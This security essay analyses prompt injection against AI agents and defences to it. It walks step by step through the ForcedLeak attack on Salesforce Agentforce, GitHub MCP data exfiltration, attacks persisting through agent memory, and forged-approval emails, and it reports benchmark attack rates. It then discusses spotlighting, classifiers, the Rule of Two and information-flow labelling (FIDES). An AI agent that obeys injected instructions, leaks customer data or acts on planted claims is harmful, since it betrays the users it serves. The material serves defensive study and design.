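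### A web form that reached the CRM

In the second case the attacker didn't even need an email address. Salesforce, a CRM provider, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that lets a firm put a form for potential customers on its website. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, conference attendees or people who respond to a marketing campaign can fill in the form, and the CRM saves what they type. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, can then read these records for the firm's employees.

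Noma Security found that text in such a form could make an agent leak other customers' data, and named the attack ForcedLeak. Noma compared the form's fields and chose the description field because it had room for multi-step instructions (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). That field holds up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025).

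The attack then took the following course:

1. The attacker submitted the form, and the CRM stored the description with the new lead.
2. An employee asked the agent to process the lead, as employees do every day.
3. The agent followed the employee's request and also the instructions in the description.
4. It searched the CRM for data on other leads, including email addresses.
5. It requested an image from an outside server and put the data in the address of the request.

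Salesforce restricted such requests to a list of approved domains, but one of those domains had expired and anyone could have bought it for about $5 (The Hacker News, 2025). A request to that domain would have passed the check and delivered the data to whoever bought it. Noma sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in alarming findings, but Salesforce confirmed the vulnerability and released patches.

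Noma reported the problem to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and disclosed it publicly on 25 September. In between, Salesforce recovered the domain, and from 8 September it enforced a list of trusted addresses for everything its agents send or generate. Administrators must add every outside domain their agents need, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Salesforce's alert, quoted by The Hacker News, describes the list as an additional control for use "after a successful prompt injection", so the company was planning for injected text to keep working.

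In August, Salesforce had also begun requiring employees to confirm some agent actions. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* lists updating a customer's contact details, creating a support case and resetting a password, among others. These prompts make it harder for injected text to change records, but they wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak's last step, since requesting an image isn't one of the listed actions.

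These fixes left the form's text in the agent's context, where it could still act as an instruction. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that another company, Capsule Security, had extracted data from Agentforce and from Microsoft's Copilot Studio through public forms. According to an account on longform.social, the Agentforce attack used a public lead form, as ForcedLeak had. Both vendors have since released patches. The second Agentforce attack suggests that blocking one route for data to leave does little to stop malicious instructions from entering, though it doesn't show that the list of trusted addresses failed.

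The CRM receives leads from the form and notes typed by employees through different routes, and it could have reported each record's route to the agent's host. A label naming the record's creator might not have been enough, though. If a CRM credits each web lead to the employee account that manages the form, the label would make a stranger's text look like a colleague's.

### Records with more than one author

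When an employee pastes a customer's email into a CRM note, the CRM may list the employee as the author because they saved the note. A host that trusts notes by employees would then trust the customer's words too.

The colleague only meant to pass on what the customer had written. He may not have noticed every sentence, especially if some were hidden as white text on a white background, which becomes ordinary text when he pastes it. Quotation marks around the passage don't help much because they are also part of the text. A customer can type a closing quotation mark and continue in what looks like the colleague's voice.

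One solution is for the host to trust a free-text field only as much as the least trusted person whose words might be in it. This is safe, but it gives almost every CRM note the same level of trust as the web form. Alternatively, the CRM could store the email as a separate item, with its sender, and link to it from the note. This records who wrote the messages that employees file with a button, but not who wrote the text they copy by hand, so the host still needs the first rule for the notes field.

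If the colleague did write every word, including a request to send the price list to a certain address, the host would identify the author correctly, but the salesperson still wouldn't have asked for the email. Her colleague can be a reliable source on the customer without having the right to direct her assistant. Provenance establishes who wrote the text, but the host also needs a rule for whose words may start an action.

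A lead from a web form raises a different problem, because one record contains fields by several authors. A typical one might look like this:

| Field | Who determines its content | Can it hold an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and company | The visitor | Yes, a short one |
| Description | The visitor | Yes, a long one |
| Country, chosen from a list | The visitor | No, if the CRM rejects values that aren't on the list |
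| Time of submission | The CRM | No |
| Sales stage, chosen from a list | An employee | No |
| Internal comment | An employee | Yes, including text pasted from elsewhere |

A single label for the whole record would be wrong for some fields. If the host treats the lead as an employee's work, it wrongly trusts the description. If it treats the lead as a stranger's work, it can't rely on the sales stage, which only employees can set. Labeling each field separately avoids both mistakes. The risk also depends on what a field can contain. A stranger chose the country and may have lied, but a value from a fixed list can't contain an instruction to send an email.

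Limiting a field's length offers less protection than restricting it to a fixed list of values. Noma preferred the long description field, but Nassi and colleagues needed only the titles of invitations, so a name field that accepts any text can probably hold enough for a simple attack.

Field labels also have to stay accurate after edits. If an employee corrects a spelling mistake in the description, many systems show her as the last person to change it, although nearly all the words are still the visitor's. To report authorship correctly, a server would have to keep the visitor as an author until someone replaces the whole text.

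The server must also return the fields separately. MCP allows structured results, but a server can also combine a record into one paragraph, and then the host can't identify where the visitor's words end. Even with separate fields, the model reads labels and contents together as text. The labels are more useful to the host's code, which can leave out the description when the salesperson only wants a count of new leads, or ask her before taking an action based on it.

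### What the agent saved earlier

Suppose the assistant can also keep notes for itself. On Monday it reads an invitation whose description claims that a customer's invoices now go to a new address, and it saves a one-line summary of the claim. The salesperson deletes the invitation on Tuesday. On Friday she asks for help with an invoice, and the assistant reads its note and uses the new address.

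The file correctly lists the assistant as the author, since the stranger never wrote that sentence. But the claim in the sentence came from the stranger, and the only evidence of that disappeared on Tuesday. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a paper on attacks through agents' memories, describes the same danger for instructions, which an agent may save as a rule or preference and apply after the original content is gone.

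Several products already save notes in this way. Among the coding assistants reviewed in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Cline and Gemini CLI keep rules they have learned, and Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions and consolidates them. Some of the memories a model writes go into the project's files, and later sessions load them into the system prompt, which holds the assistant's standing instructions. A stranger's claim in a calendar entry can thus end up in the part of the context that a model has most reason to follow.

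Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack survives such a gap between sessions in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*. They compare such attacks to stored cross-site scripting, in which someone leaves malicious code in a website's database and the code runs when another user opens the page. ForcedLeak fits this comparison well, because the text stayed in the CRM until an employee asked about the lead. Noma therefore advised firms to search their existing leads for suspicious text, which a fix to the agent would not remove.

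The researchers divide the attack into four stages. The text first enters a session (injection), and the agent then saves something derived from it (persistence). In a later session, the saved material returns to the context (incorporation) and changes what the agent says or does (activation). The agent may save a summary of the text, so a search for the original wording can miss it.

The researchers built a test agent with a memory, a workspace for files and 14 tools, in versions for online shopping, travel and finance. The agent received the attack in one session and could choose what to save. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept the saved state, and made a harmless request in a new session. They ran 486 cases with five models, three times each.

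On average, the agent saved the attacker's material in 77.4% of attempts. Saved material returned to a later context 86.3% of the time, and material that returned achieved the attacker's aim 64.6% of the time. The overall attack success rate was 41.9%. Models failed at different stages. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the material in only 37.0% of attempts but acted on it every time it returned. Llama-3.1-8B saved it in 96.3% of attempts and acted on 39.6% of what returned.

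These figures are only a rough guide to the invoice case. According to the paper, each test began with an "adversarial request" to the agent. A model may treat a request differently from a sentence in a calendar entry, so agents could save text from tool results more or less often than these figures suggest. The five models tested also don't include the strongest ones available in 2026.

Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded in 73.6% of cases, attempts to change an action in 35.5%, and attempts to change a preference in 6.8%. Xie and colleagues explain that an agent can accept a new fact as background knowledge, whereas a new preference has to override the criteria the agent already uses. The customer's new address is a false fact, and the agent has little reason to doubt something in its own notes. A false fact may also be the hardest kind of attack for a filter to catch, since a sentence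 about an address contains no command.

In the same tests, four openly available detectors for prompt injection and unsafe content caught between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the saved material returned. The results cover only these detectors, but they give little support to the idea that a host can save material freely and filter it later.

Where the agent saved the material also mattered. Material in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session came back 100% of the time. Material that the agent had to look up came back only about half the time, mostly because the agent didn't search. A host could therefore reduce the risk by keeping notes based on outside text out of the files that always load, provided it can identify those notes.

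For that, the host has to record the sources when the agent writes the note. The entry for the invoice address would list the assistant as its writer and the stranger's invitation as its source, and on Friday the host could show both to the salesperson before she sends anything. A note that draws on five documents would need to list all five. "Drawing the trust boundary around a session" discusses how such labels should spread. Nassi and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for Gemini, that the assistant may not change its saved information after a tool has brought in outside data. This rule needs no list of sources, but it would also stop the salesperson's assistant from remembering harmless information after reading her calendar.

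The host also has to control who else can write to the memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The change affected every project and survived a reboot. A host that assumed the assistant had written everything in those files would have attributed the attacker's text to the assistant.

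## Whether a model can tell data from instructions

Suppose the host has correctly recorded that a stranger wrote the description of tomorrow's meeting. It could pass that label to the model and leave the rest to it. The model would then use the description as information about the meeting and ignore any instruction in it. If models did this reliably, the salesperson would need few other safeguards. The usual argument that a model can't serve as the trust boundary has three premises:

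1. Models sometimes obey instructions that they find in data.
2. An attacker can try many times and adapt the attack after each failure.
3. A single success can be costly.

Something other than the model must therefore limit what an injected instruction can do. The best objection is that the newest models very rarely follow such instructions.

A language model receives instructions and data in a single input. The markers that separate the user's message from a tool result are part of that input, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. Training can make this behaviour very dependable, but nobody can test it on every possible text. Databases offer a firmer separation, because a programmer can send a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever the name contains.

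As with tool descriptions, a model can't ignore every instruction in data. The salesperson might ask her assistant to follow the steps in a support ticket. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that an agent encounters many legitimate instructions when it works with memories, skill files and other people. The model has to work out which instructions the user would want it to follow.

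### Training, marking and screening

AI companies train models to follow the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool result. They use training examples in which these sources conflict and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to continually generate new prompt injections for the model to practise on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training is meant to strengthen the model's resistance to injections without making it worse at legitimate tasks.

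Models have resisted direct attacks, which the user types, better than indirect attacks, which are placed in outside content. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. One likely reason is that an indirect attack sits inside material the model needs for its task.

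Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The host may enclose a tool result in unpredictable markers, insert a special character between the words or encode the whole passage. It then tells the model to treat marked text as data. Because the markers are unpredictable, a stranger writing in a CRM note can't forge one to end the marked passage early, as he could with a quotation mark. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a detection service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The technique still depends on the host knowing which text is untrusted and on the model following the instruction to treat it as data.

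Classifiers screen a tool result before the main model acts on it. Anthropic calls its version probes and runs them in many of its products. They can improve protection without changing the model. In browser tests with an attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. But an attacker can look for wording that a classifier misses, just as they can with scanners for tool descriptions.

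### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, places attacks in the output of an agent's tools. According to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, tests of this kind usually count an attack as successful when an explicit hostile instruction triggers a forbidden tool call. A developer can train a model against a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack. Nasr and colleagues made this point in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), reporting that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to persuade a model to break its own rules.

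Developers now report more demanding tests. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic cites Nasr's paper and warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security". It also breaks down many results by the number of attempts. Anthropic has dropped an older benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan because its models were scoring close to the maximum, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason.

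The main shared test is now Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. It builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI security institutes, so the benchmark is only partly independent of the companies whose models it ranks. The attacks try to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The table compares the latest results.

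| Test | Model | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan IPI, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 1 and 15 | No, fixed set chosen because it worked on several models | 0.2% and 2.0% |
| Gray Swan IPI, 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1 and 15 | No, same set | 3.1% and 20.0% |
| Gray Swan IPI, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 15 | No, larger fixed set | 8.5% |
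| OpenAI's GPT-Red test | GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | Automated attacker, also the basis of the training | 0.21% |
| Coding, Gray Swan's Shade attacker | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 200 per scenario | To the scenarios, using earlier models | 0.41–0.56% of attempts, 8–13 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 200 per scenario | To the scenarios | 0.39–0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
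| Browser use, Anthropic's own test | Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | 10 per scenario | Attacks by professional testers | 3.70–4.30% of attempts, 11–15 of 129 scenarios |

The improvements are large. The ranges cover runs with and without extended thinking. In the coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 7.03% of attempts with thinking and 17.44% without.

These numbers don't justify ranking Opus 5 above Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate within 15 attempts rose from 20.0% on the smaller Gray Swan set to 27.0% on the larger one, so the larger set is probably harder. But Astra had its safeguards switched on and Opus 5 did not. OpenAI's figure of 0.21% may also make Astra look better than it is, because the test and the training both rely on GPT-Red.

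A model that resists attacks well in one setting can do badly in another. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and about 1% against Claude Sonnet 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Mythos 5 was more robust, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases, compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5. Good results can also be short-lived. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. The later, worse figures for Opus 4.8 mean that either the newer model was weaker or the newer attacker was stronger.

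The strongest evidence against the argument seems to be that no attack in the browser test succeeded against Opus 5 when it ran with a set of safeguards called auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution, but noted that OpenAI had said in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. With no failures in 129 scenarios, the share of similar scenarios with a weakness could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and the model on its own failed in 11 to 15 scenarios. The result therefore shows what a model can achieve with checks around it, which is close to what the argument recommends.

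### Two hundred attempts

Low rates can add up. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 attempts this gives:

- at 0.4% per attempt, 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%
- at 1.5% per attempt, 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%

Even at 0.2%, an attacker would have an even chance after about 350 attempts.

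The 0.4% and 1.5% rates come from Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, respectively. They are shares of different combinations of framework and attack, so they don't give the chance that one attacker's next attempt will work. The formula only shows what would follow if they did.

Readers can check the assumption of independence using system cards that report both attempts and scenarios. The third column below shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success if every attempt had the same chance of succeeding.

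| Test of Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected | Scenarios observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with thinking | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, without thinking | 0.41% | 22 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The formula overestimates the risk every time because the successes cluster. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. Roughly one in 13 attempts worked in that scenario, which would give an attacker a 79% chance of success within 20 attempts. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the success rate in any scenario.

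Older results follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would have been 99%.

Real attackers can be weaker or stronger than those in these tests. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its assistant and risks detection with every attempt. The salesperson would notice if the stranger sent her 200 invitations. The Gray Swan tests also use only attacks that had already worked on several models, so an average attacker would probably do worse.

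However, the stranger can send an invitation to a thousand people. Anthropic notes that a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. If each of a thousand assistants had an independent 0.2% chance of obeying, there would be an 86% chance that at least one obeyed. In practice, the same text will tend to work on many assistants that use the same model, or on almost none. An attacker can first test it privately on that model, where nobody at the salesperson's firm will see the failures. He can also write a new kind of attack that none of the tests include, and a low benchmark rate is then weak evidence that the assistant will resist it.

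### When the text makes a claim

A hidden command is at least recognisable as a command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are more concerned with claims, such as an email saying that the department head has already approved a refund. Whether the assistant should act on that email depends on whether the claim is true.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what conditions it may pass. An attacker can supply a false value for any of these, such as a forged sender or an invented approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

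They derive a trade-off from this. Suppose a customer's email asks the assistant for a price list and says the salesperson promised it by phone. In one case she did promise it, and in the other an attacker invented the call. If the assistant can't check the claim and has the same information in both cases, it will send the list with the same probability *p* in both. The chance of wrongly sending it to the attacker is *p*, and the chance of wrongly withholding it from the honest customer is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Making the assistant more cautious lowers the first chance but raises the second by the same amount.

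The proof is correct, but it assumes that the two cases look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that such pairs exist in every deployment, and that a trusted source of verification would remove them. The claim in their title therefore depends on a further prediction, that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents gain autonomy. This is plausible for an assistant that works unsupervised for hours, but the salesperson's assistant can ask her whether she made the promise.

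A host can still avoid the attack despite the trade-off. If it never sends a price list because of a claim in an email, it sets *p* to zero but delays honest customers. If one such email in 1,000 is an attack, refusing is the better policy whenever a leak does more than 999 times as much harm as a delay. A leaked customer database probably does that much harm, though a leaked price list may not.

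The proof isn't specific to language models. A human secretary or a program outside the model would face the same trade-off if they had the same information. The theorem therefore doesn't show that moving the decision out of the model helps. Additional information does help, such as an answer from the salesperson or a verified record of who wrote the email. The stranger's invitation is largely outside the theorem's scope, because the salesperson only asked about her day, and it's hard to think of circumstances in which mailing out customer notes would be part of the answer. In principle, a model could refuse every such instruction and still do everything she asked.

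The experiments are more worrying than the theorem because they include cases where the assistant should have refused to send anything, since the user had asked only for something like a summary of her mail. Ordinary emails with a false claim of approval made Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message in 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let an attacking model revise the emails up to 15 times in each of three runs, and the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Most of the successful emails made the approval appear to come from the user. Without further revision, the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

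The set-up favoured the attacker, which knew the assistant's standing instructions. These included sending mail without asking the user whenever the assistant judged this appropriate. Any sent message counted as a success, even a routine acknowledgement, so the result doesn't show that the same emails could steal a database. Opus 5 and Astra came out after the paper and may do better. But the attack success rate on the same model rose from under 1% to 97%, which is strong evidence that a low rate against fixed attacks doesn't predict how well a model will withstand a determined attacker.

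Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested defences on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which either claimed that the assistant had authority to act or made a neutral request. Two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is hard to fault the classifiers for this, because they saw only the email, and the same claim of authority can be true or false. But the test does show that screening for suspicious wording can't determine whether a claim is true.

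Training did no better in this test. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, sent an unauthorised message in response to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original model. Neither version sent anything in response to 4,300 injections written by people, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original. The training may have taught SecAlign to ignore outside content altogether, even when the user wanted a warning about it. The test covered one training method on one older model, so the result may not apply to the methods used to train Opus 5 or Astra.

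Clear instructions from the user were more effective. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with a request to write to an outsider, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said beforehand that emails to outsiders needed her approval, both rates fell to zero, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 65% to 12%. No attacker was adapting the emails in these scenarios, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they look.

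### What a single success costs

A single successful injection can do serious harm with some assistants but not with others. If the salesperson's assistant had only `list_events` and no way to send data out, an injected instruction could at worst give her a wrong answer about her day, which might make her miss a meeting. A model that obeys such instructions once in 500 attempts would be good enough for this, and further checks might take more of her time than the attacks do.

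With all four of her tools connected, a successful injection could leak customer data, and no one can recall a sent email. Anthropic calls injections especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. Replacing her model with one that resists ten times as many attacks would make a leak much less likely, but a leak could still expose just as much data. Reducing that amount requires limits that hold even when the model obeys the stranger, which are covered in "Drawing the trust boundary around a session".

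## Drawing the trust boundary around a session

Giving one model all of the salesperson's tools for calendar, customer notes and mail is dangerous, even though none of them is especially dangerous by itself. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol therefore treat risk as a property of the session. For example, they say that one can't judge whether a tool called `search_emails` is safe without knowing which other tools the agent has.

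A session here means everything that shares one model context: the user's messages, the metadata of all connected tools and every result so far. The July revision removed sessions between client and server, but not this kind. Only the host has access to the whole session, so the host has to enforce any limits on it.

### Counting capabilities

The best-known test for a dangerous combination is the "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can steal a user's data if her agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The salesperson's assistant has all three.

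| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Her appointments | Invitations from anyone | No |
| `get_contact_notes` | Customer notes | Text pasted from customers' mail | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| `run_command` | Files on her laptop | Anything it downloads or opens | Yes, unless someone has confined it |

Disconnecting the CRM wouldn't make this assistant safe, because the calendar supplies both private data and untrusted content. If she disconnected `send_email` instead, `run_command` could still send data out, so she would have to disconnect both tools to break the combination.

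Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) turned a similar list into a design rule. Under the rule, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should do at most two of three things within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta's example, Email-Bot, needs all three because it summarises new mail from various senders, reads the existing inbox and sends replies. The salesperson's assistant also needs all three.

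Meta's list is broader than Willison's because it includes changes of state. Suppose the invitation tells an assistant to delete next week's appointments. The trifecta doesn't describe this attack because no data leaves the firm, but the salesperson still misses her meetings. Meta's rule counts the deletion as a change of state, but it allows an agent to combine such changes with untrusted inputs if the agent has no access to sensitive systems or private data. An assistant that reads public web pages and posts on the firm's public account would satisfy the rule, yet instructions on a stranger's page could make it publish an insult in the firm's name.

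The other pairs also leave risks. An agent that reads untrusted text and private data but can't act may still give a false answer that its user acts on. An agent that never reads outside text can still delete the wrong file. The diagram that accompanies the rule, shown on Conffab, labels every pair "Safe", but the rule's stated aim is only to avoid the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection.

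Both tests also depend on what the developer counts as untrusted input. A developer who looks only at tool results would miss the currency converter's poisoned description. If an assistant had that converter, a private database and a mail tool, the developer could count two properties when it has three.

### One server with all three capabilities

In May 2025, a month after demonstrating tool poisoning, Invariant Labs showed that a single server can give an agent the whole trifecta. GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent work in them on the user's behalf. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an outsider could use this server to obtain private data.

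The user in the demonstration had one public and one private repository. An attacker opened an issue, a public report usually used for bugs and requests, in the public repository. When the user asked his assistant to work on that repository, the assistant read the issue, followed the instructions in it, fetched private information and posted it publicly. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025) points out that a single server supplied the private data, the malicious instructions and the means of sending the data out.

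The attack didn't exploit a bug in the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works with the user's account, so the agent could read whatever the user could read. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers called the problem architectural. They said that developers could avoid it by checking each action, but suspected that many choose "always allow" instead.

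Keeping servers apart, an MCP design principle, doesn't help when the data never leaves a single server. Vetting wouldn't have helped either, since the server was GitHub's own and worked as intended. The NSA blames the blanket access that users grant this server instead of permissions for particular repositories and operations. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the attack by keeping private data out of the session. But a developer who needs both repositories at once can't use such a token. The host would then have to track which text came from the private repository and block attempts to publish it in the public one.

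### Two labels on every item

Information-flow control is an established way to do this. It attaches labels to data and updates them whenever a program copies or combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, applies it to AI agents.

Each item gets an integrity label, which records who could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may see it. In the simplest version, the integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". (Who counts as trusted is a matter of authorship, covered under "Who wrote the data a tool returns".) The confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers, *R*. When the model combines two items *x* and *y*, the result takes the lower integrity and the stricter confidentiality:

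- The result is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
- Its readers are *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*), the people who may read both items.

If the sales and support teams may read one note, and the sales and finance teams may read another, only the sales team may read a summary of the two.

Everything the model writes takes the combined label of its whole context, because nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced its output. Before carrying out a call, the host checks two policies. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment or an email, only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The second allows a call that passes on data only if every recipient is permitted to read the data.

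Suppose that everyone in the salesperson's firm may read her appointments, but only the sales team may read the customer notes. The stranger's text is untrusted and public. Some of the notes contain text from customers, so they are untrusted too. The host treats her own question as trusted and public, which is Costa and colleagues' default. The attack now runs as follows.

| Step | Host's decision | Context afterwards |
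|---|---|---|
| She asks about tomorrow | No check needed | Trusted, anyone may read |
| `list_events` for tomorrow | Allowed: it changes nothing and stays inside the firm | Untrusted, staff only |
| `get_contact_notes` for the customer the stranger named | Allowed for the same reasons | Untrusted, sales team only |
| `send_email` with the notes to the stranger's address | Blocked: untrusted text influenced the call, and the recipient isn't on the sales team | Unchanged |

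The labels lead to the same decision however the stranger words the invitation, so the host doesn't have to recognise the stranger's instruction or detect that the model has obeyed it. The assistant can still answer the salesperson, because she is allowed to read everything in the context. It can't use `run_command` at this point, because running a command is also a consequential action.

The host let the stranger choose whose notes the assistant fetched. This is acceptable only because the notes can't be sent out afterwards and the CRM is inside the firm. If an outside company ran the CRM server, the request's argument could itself carry data out.

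Either label alone would have stopped this email, so the firm has some protection if one of them is wrong. If the calendar server wrongly marked the invitation as a colleague's work, and staff had typed all the notes, the context would count as trusted, but the host would still block the email because of who may read the notes. If the CRM wrongly marked the notes as public, the host would still block the email because of the integrity label.

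Each policy is weaker alone. With only the confidentiality policy, the stranger could make the assistant send an abusive email to the whole sales team. The integrity policy alone would stop untrusted text from making the assistant send notes to an outsider, but the assistant could still do so by mistake. Costa and colleagues consider the second risk more acceptable, since the user probably intended a disclosure made in a trusted context.

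Together, the two policies can also block actions the salesperson wants. For example, she might ask the assistant to look at tomorrow's meetings and email a summary to a colleague in sales. The colleague is allowed to read everything in the summary, but the email fails the integrity check because the context became untrusted when the calendar returned the invitation.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES to avoid such refusals. A planner is the part of the host that decides what the model sees and which calls go ahead. When a result contains an item with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the item in its own memory and gives the model only a placeholder. The model can use the placeholder as an argument without reading the stored text.

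For the summary, the salesperson's assistant would receive her own entries, with placeholders in place of the stranger's text. It would pass the calendar and customer notes to a separate model that has no tools (see "Protecting tools that read"), and that model's summary would go into another placeholder. The assistant would then call `send_email` with the colleague's address and the placeholder. The salesperson's request determined the tool and the recipient, so both are trusted. A FIDES policy can allow an untrusted message body as long as the tool and recipient are trusted, and under that policy the email would go out.

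This protects the action, but the stranger's words can still distort the summary that the colleague receives. A firm that can't accept this risk would also have to require a trusted body.

Some requests depend on what the untrusted text contains. If the user asks for a calendar entry only if somebody has proposed a meeting, the main model needs to know whether anybody has. FIDES can have the separate model answer with only "yes" or "no", or with a choice from a fixed list, and show that answer to the main model. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can't use it to pass a new instruction to the main model.

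The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and, in their count, 36 attacks across four simulated workplaces. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran each test five times. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that the attacker had achieved nothing the policies were meant to prevent.

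The zero is less surprising given that the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks from the start. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it can't measure how often labels would be wrong in a real calendar or CRM.

The percentage of tasks completed fell substantially. The table shows this percentage when there was no attack. The averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

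| Workplace | Basic planner, no checks | One label for the whole context, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed more tasks than the planner with a single label, except in Travel, where many tools could run in an untrusted context and placeholders only made the work harder. Its completion rate was still about 34 points lower than the unprotected planner's. With o1, a stronger model, its lead over the single-label planner grew from 8 to 16 points. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3 points, but that figure compares planners using o1 with the checks switched off. It measures how well the model handles placeholders and excludes losses from tasks that a policy would block.

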